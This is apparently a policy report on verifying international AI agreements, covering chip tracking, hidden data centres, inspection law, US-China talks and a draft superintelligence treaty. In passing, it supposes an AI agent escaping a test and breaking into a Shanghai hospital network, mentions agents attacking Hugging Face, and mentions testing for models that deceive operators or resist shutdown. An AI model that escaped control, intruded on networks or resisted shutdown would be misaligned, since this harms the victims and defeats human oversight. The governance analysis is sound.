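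*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another method, in which inspectors capture all the traffic at the connection between the data centre and the outside world. They stamp the traffic with the time and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If they later ask about a particular day, the owner has to show that the declared work matches the recorded hashes. The inspectors don't need to open a server or trust the chips inside.

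Tracking new chips is feasible because so few factories make them. If tracking fails, the authorities have the crude option of halting production at those factories. Similarly, if monitoring a known data centre leaves doubts, they can cut its power, but they can't do this to a data centre they haven't found.

### Why hidden data centres are the weak point

The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

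Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, or roughly 3 million. It lists only sites that researchers could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency should be able to find many more.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis.

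Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more candidates to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but to cover those above 0.1 megawatts, they would also have to distinguish data centres from millions of other businesses with similar electricity bills.

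As algorithms improve, violations can move to these smaller sites. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100 chips six months to train today. At Barnett's slowest rate of improvement, which cuts the computation needed to a third each year, about 1,100 chips could do the same job in the same time after two years, and about 120 after four. Satellites could probably find the 10,000-chip site but not the 120-chip one.

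The other two tasks get more expensive as the threshold falls, because more companies come under the rules, but they don't become impossible in the same way. Inspectors monitor known chips one by one, so they can do this however few chips it takes to break the agreement. If tracking worked perfectly, they would only need to search for chips sold before the agreement began. That is a reason to start tracking early, since every untracked chip sold in the meantime is another they would have to find.

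All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a determined government could keep secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The million or so chips that are unaccounted for set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest site.

### Six layers of evidence

No single method is good enough, so inspectors would combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself.

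| Layer | Main weakness | Does it need the inspected side's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Untrusted suppliers, unsolved technical problems | Yes |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Yes |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Need separate trusted computers for the analysis | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Partly |
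| Interviews with staff | Depend on how well people lie | Yes |
| National intelligence | Other countries can hardly check the findings | No |

Anyone trying to cheat would look for the weakest point, so strong monitoring of declared sites adds little if nobody is searching for undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues expect determined cheaters to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Equipment is also a problem, because precise measurements could require one device per chip, or millions in total.

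The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might have noticed a violation. But this protection weakens as AI does more of the work, because a secret project then needs fewer people who could report it.

Developers also worry that inspectors would steal their models. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by letting two parties combine secret data inside protected hardware that releases only an agreed result. An inspector could test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably break the current versions.

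The six layers cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months. A government that wanted to limit AI research as well would have to look at much smaller experiments.

### Checking limits on research

The argument for restricting AI research is that better algorithms weaken limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions but leaves open which research governments should ban. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

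Research is harder to detect than training. According to an earlier study that Scher cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could review the training code on all monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had published or declared. A secret group could still invent a method on a few chips, but it would risk discovery when it tried to use the method at scale.

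Inspectors could also focus on researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of them can advance the frontier of AI. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best means of detecting secret projects, and financial rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and report only apparent violations to inspectors.

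Scher's hardest case is again the secret data centre. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a government with hidden chips and a capable model would need few researchers, leaving few people to interview or persuade to talk. Restrictions on research also carry greater political risks than restrictions on chips. Software that monitors researchers' computers for forbidden ideas could equally help a government suppress legitimate science or political opponents, a danger Scher acknowledges.

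### Who has to say yes

Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at what is technically possible, and warn that legal barriers and disputes over sovereignty may stop inspectors sooner. Each method needs somebody's consent:

| Method | Who must agree today | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records and test results | The company | The European Commission, China's internet regulator and South Korea's science ministry can demand some of them |
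| Examining the weights | The company | The Commission can ask for access; the US Commerce Department and, under draft rules, China's commerce ministry can restrict their export |
| Entering a data centre | The owner | A US court can issue a warrant where a law provides for inspections; South Korea's ministry can inspect companies covered by its AI law |
| Attaching devices to chips | The owner | No AI law in force in the eight systems clearly lets a regulator require this |
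| Interviewing staff | The employee, and the government if the work is secret | California protects some whistleblowers |
| Tracking chips from the factory | The manufacturer or its government | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States matter most |
| Satellite images | Nobody | None |

Russia's November draft rules would require the security agencies to agree before a model gets a special status, but they include no procedure for foreign inspection. British, Japanese and Indian officials depend on the cooperation of the AI company concerned, as do the METR staff inside Anthropic.

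Even a regulator that can demand information can't necessarily share it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only if they have signed confidentiality arrangements with it. China's Data Security Law requires official approval before a company gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Neither law was written with treaty inspectors in mind, so an agreement would have to specify how these rules apply to them.

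Whistleblowers who talk to international inspectors could also face legal risks. California's law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but does not mention an international inspectorate. In Russia, confidential cooperation with a foreign or international organisation against the country's security has been a crime since 2022, and prosecutors could interpret that broadly. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would therefore need each member to change its law to make talking to inspectors legal and safe.

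Devices inside or beside the chips raise the question of sovereignty most directly, since human inspectors at least need permission to enter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the designers of one such system doubt that fully automatic checks are feasible, partly because governments would see them as violating their sovereignty.

### How inspectors enter a chemical plant

Governments have solved much of this problem before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1997, opens private factories to foreign inspectors because many ordinary chemicals can also be used in weapons. Article VI of the text published by the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, requires each member to subject the relevant plants on its territory to verification. Because the treaty binds governments and not companies, each member also needs its own law to bind the plants'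 owners. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, and a national authority inside the energy ministry handles declarations, inspections and licences, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The American version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, shows how the consent of a company, a court and a security agency can fit together:

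1. The OPCW notifies the US government, which tells the plant's owner, normally within six hours for a routine inspection.
2. The government asks for the owner's consent. The owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason".
3. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows that the site and the visit meet the law's conditions.
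4. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law.

A country that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge" inspection. If the site's owner refuses, the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law.

An AI treaty could copy this procedure, and private ownership of the data centres would then be no great obstacle. But several of the limits in the American law would cause trouble if Congress copied them too:

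- **Frequency.** A judge can't authorise a routine inspection of most industrial plants if it would be the site's third that year. For plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals, the visit must also not take the national total above 20. Koopmanschap and Barten's system starts with inspectors who have continuous access.
- **Research data.** Inspectors can't see it unless the convention requires them to. At an AI laboratory, research data may be most of what they came for.
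- **Samples.** No sample may leave the United States for analysis. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on taking weights abroad, so inspectors would need trusted computers on American soil.
- **Inspectors.** The president can object to an individual inspector, and the U.S. Code does not allow any court to review the objection.

The frequency limit works only if occasional visits are enough. A chemical plant changes slowly and leaves residues, but a data centre can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one within minutes.

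The most important limit is the president's power under the U.S. Code to deny any inspection that may threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Article IX only lets the inspected country protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. Nobody has tested this conflict between American law and the treaty, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

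That record may mean that the threat of a surprise visit deters cheating, or that governments find it too provocative to accuse another country openly. If the second explanation is true, an AI agreement should not depend on a similar right. Scher instead suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge the host country has agreed to. This would allow a search without one government having to accuse another in public, although the host's police would still have to let the inspectors in.

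### What nuclear inspectors don't see

The IAEA also works by consent. A country signs a safeguards agreement, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the agency can start a "special inspection" if routine visits and other sources don't provide enough information. When the agency asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments learned something from the refusal itself, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

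Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA have also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Those agencies would matter even more for AI, because chips do not give off radiation that a border guard could detect. American and Soviet arms control treaties, beginning with SALT I in 1972, prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring.

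Nuclear inspections have large exceptions for national security. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, accept inspections only under voluntary agreements. The American agreement excludes activities of "direct national security significance", and the US government decides which activities qualify. Countries without nuclear weapons must place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, but their agreements let them withdraw some of it from safeguards for military uses that the treaty allows, such as submarine reactors.

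The exemption for nuclear-weapon states is tolerable because the treaty lets them keep their weapons, and inspections are mainly meant to stop other countries from acquiring them. An agreement to limit frontier AI would instead have to restrain the United States and China above all. If they kept the exemption they have under the nuclear system, inspectors would spend their time in countries that lack the computing power to break the agreement.

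### Military and security exemptions

Existing AI rules already leave out most military and security work.

| Framework | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI that serves only national defence or security |
| Russia's ethics code | Everything except civil systems |
| Russia's law on large models | The duties reach only developers with a special status, so a defence project could stay outside by not applying |
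| China's generative AI rules | Anything a developer does not offer to the mainland public, which includes military systems |
| US Executive Order 14409 | It sets up a voluntary review of companies' models and does not limit the government's own use |
| California and New York laws | They place duties on companies and give the states no authority over the federal military |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence, and security activities if the government chooses |
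| UN panel and Dialogue | All military AI |

Britain, Japan and India have no binding safety duties for frontier models in the first place, so they have nothing to exempt.

Each exemption makes sense within its own law. A consumer regulator should not oversee a missile programme, and a legislature may want to supervise its armed forces by other means. But the exemptions would make compliance hard for inspectors to verify. The same chips and weights can serve civil and military purposes, so a government could move a forbidden training run into an exempt building and use the same code.

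Even a small security exemption would be enough to undermine verification. If governments exempted 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips from inspection, about 200,000 chips would go unchecked, enough for 20 sites of 10,000. Hidden data centres are difficult to find, but a government that could declare a site military would not need to hide it. The security exemption is therefore a larger gap than any technical one. It would also protect governments, the actors best able to cheat, since a secret government project is the first threat on Scher's list.

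Companies can't fill this gap, because a developer that cannot see how the armed forces use its model, as Anthropic could not, has no information about that use to give an inspector.

Governments are unlikely to drop the exemption, but they could narrow it. They might agree on a maximum number of chips for military use and let inspectors count the chips without seeing what they are used for. Power meters could show whether a site was using far more electricity than that number of chips needs. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted something comparable when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But the permitted chips could also be used for training, so the total would have to be too small to train a frontier model. Armed forces that increasingly rely on AI would resist that limit, and it would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

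### Does state control make verification easier?

A government that controls its AI companies may seem able to make more credible promises about them. It doesn't have to persuade a dozen boards of directors or defend its orders in court. It may already have a register of models and data centres, and it can order a company to admit inspectors immediately. By this reasoning, China or Russia could carry out an inspection agreement more easily than the United States, where Anthropic or Google could refuse and demand a warrant.

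The argument is partly right for declared sites, where an international inspector would need fewer approvals and a company would have little hope of resisting. But a country with private industry can get much the same result by statute, as the chemical weapons law does by letting a judge override an owner's refusal.

State control also doesn't by itself give a government the information it needs to verify compliance. Chinese officials learn from the country's filing system how a chatbot answers questions, and Russian officials will learn under their rules who owns a model and whether it respects traditional values. Neither country's published AI rules require developers to report how many chips they used for a training run. The EU owns none of the companies, but it asks them to notify it when a model is about to pass its compute threshold, so on paper it learns more about training than the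 Chinese or Russian rules require.

State control probably makes verification harder at undeclared sites. A government may want to catch a private company that cheats, and can send police, tax inspectors or auditors, but if the government itself is cheating, those same officials help to hide the project. Foreign inspectors then lose the local regulator as an ally and have to rely on satellites, spies and employees brave enough to talk. Baker and colleagues' whistleblower programme includes regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, to make it harder for a government to silence them. That safeguard matters most where a developer can't refuse the state, but the state would have to agree to it.

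Private ownership doesn't guarantee openness either. The NSA persuaded three American companies to pause sensitive research in secret, and a company with large defence contracts has its own reasons to stay quiet. A rival government would therefore learn little from whether a laboratory is public or private. It would learn more from whether its own inspectors could enter without the permission of the people they were checking, and whether engineers could speak to them without being detained.

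## Agreements between states on AI safety

The United States and China are still far from letting inspectors into each other's data centres. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for news of AI incidents. An American minister says they also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government has published a text committing it to this.

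### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths among the results and does not mention AI. Four days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had also agreed on talks between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

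The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated AI mainly as a security risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Chinese officials saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks once did.

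Under Trump, trade negotiators took over discussions of AI with China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng just before the September summit, and that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg adds that looser chip controls were among President Xi Jinping's main requests that week, so the two sides were discussing AI safety and chip sales at the same time.

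On 24 September, the day of the White House talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and called for AI to remain under human control. The following night, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were necessary, but gave no details. They discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The American rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers took effect the same day.

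### What each government put in writing

| Summit | American text | Chinese text | Claims without a joint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | No mention of AI | The leaders agreed on a government dialogue | None |
| September, Washington | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next session "by November"; channel for SI incidents | "AI Dialogue", next session "in November"; channel for AI incidents | Bessent's proposal to cover national security incidents |
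| November, Shenzhen | Nothing on military AI | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Trump on guardrails; Bessent on military decisions |

The September texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), keeps "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but in Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, the term appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks.

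The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that Trump means AI in general. It could matter a great deal in a binding agreement, because a lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" must involve a system well beyond human ability, which would exclude an ordinary AI agent hacking into a bank.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a session nor the opening of the channel. It reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The statement about human control is Xi's, so it does not show that Trump made the same commitment.

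Bessent's claim about military decisions has even less support. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua's English report and its Chinese-language account of the talks do not mention these decisions. Udinmwen adds that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

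The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records an earlier promise from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but a later official could deny that anyone had agreed to it.

### How news of an incident would travel

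The September texts do not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the telephone linked governments that controlled their own missiles. With AI, a private company will often know about an incident before its government does.

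Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a hospital in Shanghai. The company may not notice. When outside researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in 2026, the company was not yet monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. The hospital might find the intruder first without knowing that it was an AI agent or whose it was.

The company would then need to tell somebody, but no federal law specific to frontier models requires it to. As with the Hugging Face break-in, California's law probably would not require a report either if nobody was hurt. If the company did report to California, the state could pass the report to the federal government but would not have to.

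Next, a federal official has to decide whether to notify China, and neither government has announced who that official is. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury does not test models. The National Security Agency (NSA) is more likely to understand the attack, but it has reasons to keep quiet. The agent may have used a software flaw that American networks still contain, or shown an ability that the NSA would like to keep secret.

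In the opposite case, a Chinese developer's agent gets into an American bank. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules mainly cover harm to the operator's own systems, so a developer whose agent damaged a foreign network might not have to report it. The government's November plans only encourage companies to report AI incidents. If the CAC did find out, it would still have to inform whoever runs the channel, who so far appear to be the trade officials around He Lifeng.

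| Step | United States | China | Why the news might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Developer or victim | Developer or victim | Poor monitoring; the victim cannot identify the agent |
| The home government learns | Mostly voluntary; California covers severe cases | Duty for serious cyber incidents, encouragement for AI incidents | The event falls outside the definitions |
| Agencies share it | State office to federal agencies, or NSA to Treasury | CAC to the trade negotiators | The agency that knows is not the one that talks to the other side |
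| Somebody decides to notify | No official named | No official named | Secrecy, embarrassment or fear of blame |
| The other side acts | Warns companies and agencies | Warns companies and agencies | The warning is too vague, or the recipient doubts it |

Mistrust could stop information from passing between governments even if every office did its job. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks let Americans see where Chinese AI is going and understand its vulnerabilities and "how to exploit it". Beijing therefore has as good a reason to say little as Washington has to keep talking. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators were already suspicious, and some argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead.

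The two countries have had trouble with crisis calls before. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. In the September list, the two militaries separately promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Until they do, officials may not know whether to handle an incident with a military AI system through the AI channel or through military contacts.

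The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, is a useful precedent. It requires a country to give notice of a radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. A similar AI agreement between two countries could require notice when an agent enters a system in the other country without permission, even if it does no damage. The agreement would also need a deadline, an office on duty in each country and an assurance that giving notice is not an admission of guilt. But it would still depend on developers telling their own governments about these incidents, and the United States could not guarantee that without a new federal law.

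### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a far stronger agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. The argument for such a drastic step is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be much higher than the risks governments accept from nuclear power.

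The draft limits training by the amount of computation:

| New training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would start at a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training the 500-billion-parameter example model would take 60 times the computation allowed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so developers could not train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

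Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the useful speed assumed for the example model, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, they perform 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second together:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about five years

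A group with 16 unmonitored chips would therefore need about five years to complete a forbidden run. It would need only 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the threshold for seeking approval, so the chip limit helps enforce the ban much more than the approval requirement. Current American policy is far looser, allowing an overseas data centre to rent roughly 760 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. Those chips could complete a forbidden run in about 38 days.

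The draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken the limits. At Barnett's slowest rate of algorithmic improvement, a model trained two years from now with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be about as capable as one trained today with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful countries. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks, and each of the two governments would also verify compliance by its own means. Members would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and visa bans on countries that refused to take part, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

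Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped while others continued, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore needs nearly every country to join, and it assumes that the two powers could persuade or pressure the rest to do so. The governments that joined China's new AI organisation, which presents itself as a forum for cooperation and development, may not accept a council of two superpowers deciding which models they can train.

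### Powers that governments would have to create first

A president could sign such an agreement, but neither superpower has the domestic rules to carry it out.

| What the draft requires | Nearest rule or practice in the United States | Nearest rule or practice in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban training above a limit | None | None |
| Approve and monitor smaller runs | None | Ethics review, often by the developer's own committee |
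| Find chips and put them under monitoring | Export controls, which do not cover domestic use | No published register of AI chips |
| Restrict research | An informal pause on AI codebreaking research | Ethics review |
| Admit foreign inspectors | Only under treaties in other fields, such as chemical weapons | The same |

In the United States, a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress would then have to write the ban into law, fund the monitoring and give judges a way to authorise inspections. Chip owners might demand compensation if the government made them move their chips to monitored sites. Researchers could argue that a ban on publishing or discussing certain algorithms violated their freedom of speech. The SAFE AI draft in Congress, which might let officials limit the pace of AI progress, comes closest to granting the necessary powers, but it is not yet a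 formal bill.

The Chinese government would face fewer obstacles in court, but it too would need technical staff, a register of chips and a rule that covers training. The AI rules in Russia and the EU also give officials no power to forbid a training run as such.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they include a version that governments could introduce in stages. They also list its drawbacks: the United States would give up its technological lead, useful AI would arrive later, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse the new powers. These drawbacks are easier to justify the more likely one thinks extinction is, and experts disagree widely about that likelihood. An early agreement on monitoring alone would have smaller drawbacks, and governments could still use it if they later decided a ban was necessary.

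### Would more state authority help?

Any strong agreement would give governments more power over AI developers, which Scher and colleagues think is unavoidable. They describe the heads of AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each continues because the others would anyway. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race for that reason. A government can bind all of its developers at once, so none falls behind the others by stopping. The draft requires only a small number of countries to approve changes, so that members can react quickly to new technology.

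Others expect concentrated control to make matters worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a secret government project to build superintelligence would alarm rivals and invite sabotage. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council in September that control by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards of closed American models prevented his team from using them for defence, so the team turned to an open Chinese model. His argument is more about access than treaties, but an agreement that put all strong models under state control would take away open models like the one his team used.

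Events in 2026 support part of each position. In June, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. The NSA persuaded three competing laboratories to pause research on breaking encryption, although each might have hesitated to stop alone. China blocked the sale of Manus to Meta. If the US and Chinese presidents promised each other that they would keep a particular model off the market, both could probably honor that promise for a while.

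But one signature binds American developers less firmly than it seems to. Anthropic chose not to challenge the June letter in court, although the Commerce Department's legal grounds were weak. A company facing a ban on its next training run would have more reason to sue, because it would have much more to lose. A judge could then block the ban, leaving Trump unable to keep his promise to Xi.

There is also good evidence for the worry about secrecy. The United States keeps its framework for testing frontier models secret even from allies. The NSA's pause on codebreaking research illustrates the problem, because a rival would welcome such restraint but could not confirm it. Officials in Beijing might equally suspect that the agency had reserved the research for itself. Both governments also restrict AI exports on national security grounds, which gives them further reasons not to show each other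 their models.

Dependence on one leader is a problem in both the United States and China. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and he rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi has been more consistent in public, but Chinese courts and legislators could hardly hold him to a promise if he changed his mind.

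The current arrangement in the United States is probably the worst one for an international agreement. A few officials have enough informal power to stop a company, but there is no public procedure that another country could rely on. A law would make promises harder to withdraw, and foreign governments could read it to learn what American officials can do. Military projects would still be secret, and a law that put every frontier laboratory under the intelligence agencies could increase secrecy. Scher and colleagues are right that governments need power over developers, but a regulator that publishes its rules could use that power with much less risk of alarming a rival.

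### Agreements that fit present powers

At the Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to check whether others were keeping their commitments, and finally a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

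The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited biological weapons since 1975, however they are made, so a ban on AI-made ones would add little by itself. A new agreement would be more useful if each government promised to make its developers test whether their models can help make such weapons and block that ability. The United States would need a law to require this, while China's internet regulator could add the test to its filing system for AI services offered to the public.

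The United States and China could go some way towards four other agreements without new laws:

| Agreement | What both governments can do now | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Pass on what they know | A shared definition and a reliable duty on developers to report |
| Shared test methods | Publish and compare methods | A safe way to share tests of dangerous abilities |
| Human control of military decisions | Give orders to their own forces | A way to check the other side |
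| Common release standards | Compare their reviews, and China can hold back public services | An American law, and rules for open weights |

**Incident notice** is the best place to start, because the presidents have already agreed to it in writing and each side gains even if the other is only partly honest. The first version could cover two or three kinds of event, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital, bank or power company in the other country. Officials could rehearse with invented cases before a real incident, and would soon learn whether the Treasury and the NSA, or the CAC and the commerce ministry, can agree on a message within a few hours.

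**Shared test methods** would make such messages easier to understand. The two countries' testers could begin with open-weight Chinese models, which Americans can already download and study without permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. If Chinese testers repeated those tests and got similar results, each side would have more reason to trust the other's measurements.

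A rival can use a detailed test of hacking ability to improve its weapons. Tests for whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown are safer to share. Both governments want to avoid those failures in their own systems, and China's newest safety framework already describes them.

**Human control of military decisions** requires no new powers, since each president already commands his country's armed forces. The difficulty is defining "involved". An officer who approves a computer's list of 100 targets in five minutes, an average of three seconds each, could truthfully claim to have been involved. A useful text would specify which decisions a person must make, such as launching a nuclear weapon or attacking a new target, and require that the person have enough time and information to refuse.

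Neither side could tell from outside whether the other was keeping such a promise. Both might keep it anyway, because commanders have their own reasons not to let software start a war. Putting Bessent's account in writing would be a small first step, since it would show whether Beijing agrees that the conversation ended as he described.

**Common release standards** are the most ambitious of the four. The American review mainly covers cyber capabilities, while the Chinese filing system focuses far more on political content. The two governments could start by agreeing that developers should test any new frontier model for a short list of dangerous abilities and give the results to their own government before release.

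Even that would leave out open-weight models unless both governments became less lenient toward them. A standard that covered only closed models would fall mostly on American companies and could make publishing the weights the easier way to release a dangerous model. The US government would be unlikely to accept such a standard without similar tests for open models. The Chinese government, which presents open AI as a benefit to developing countries, would want proof that those tests were not another way to hold Chinese companies back.
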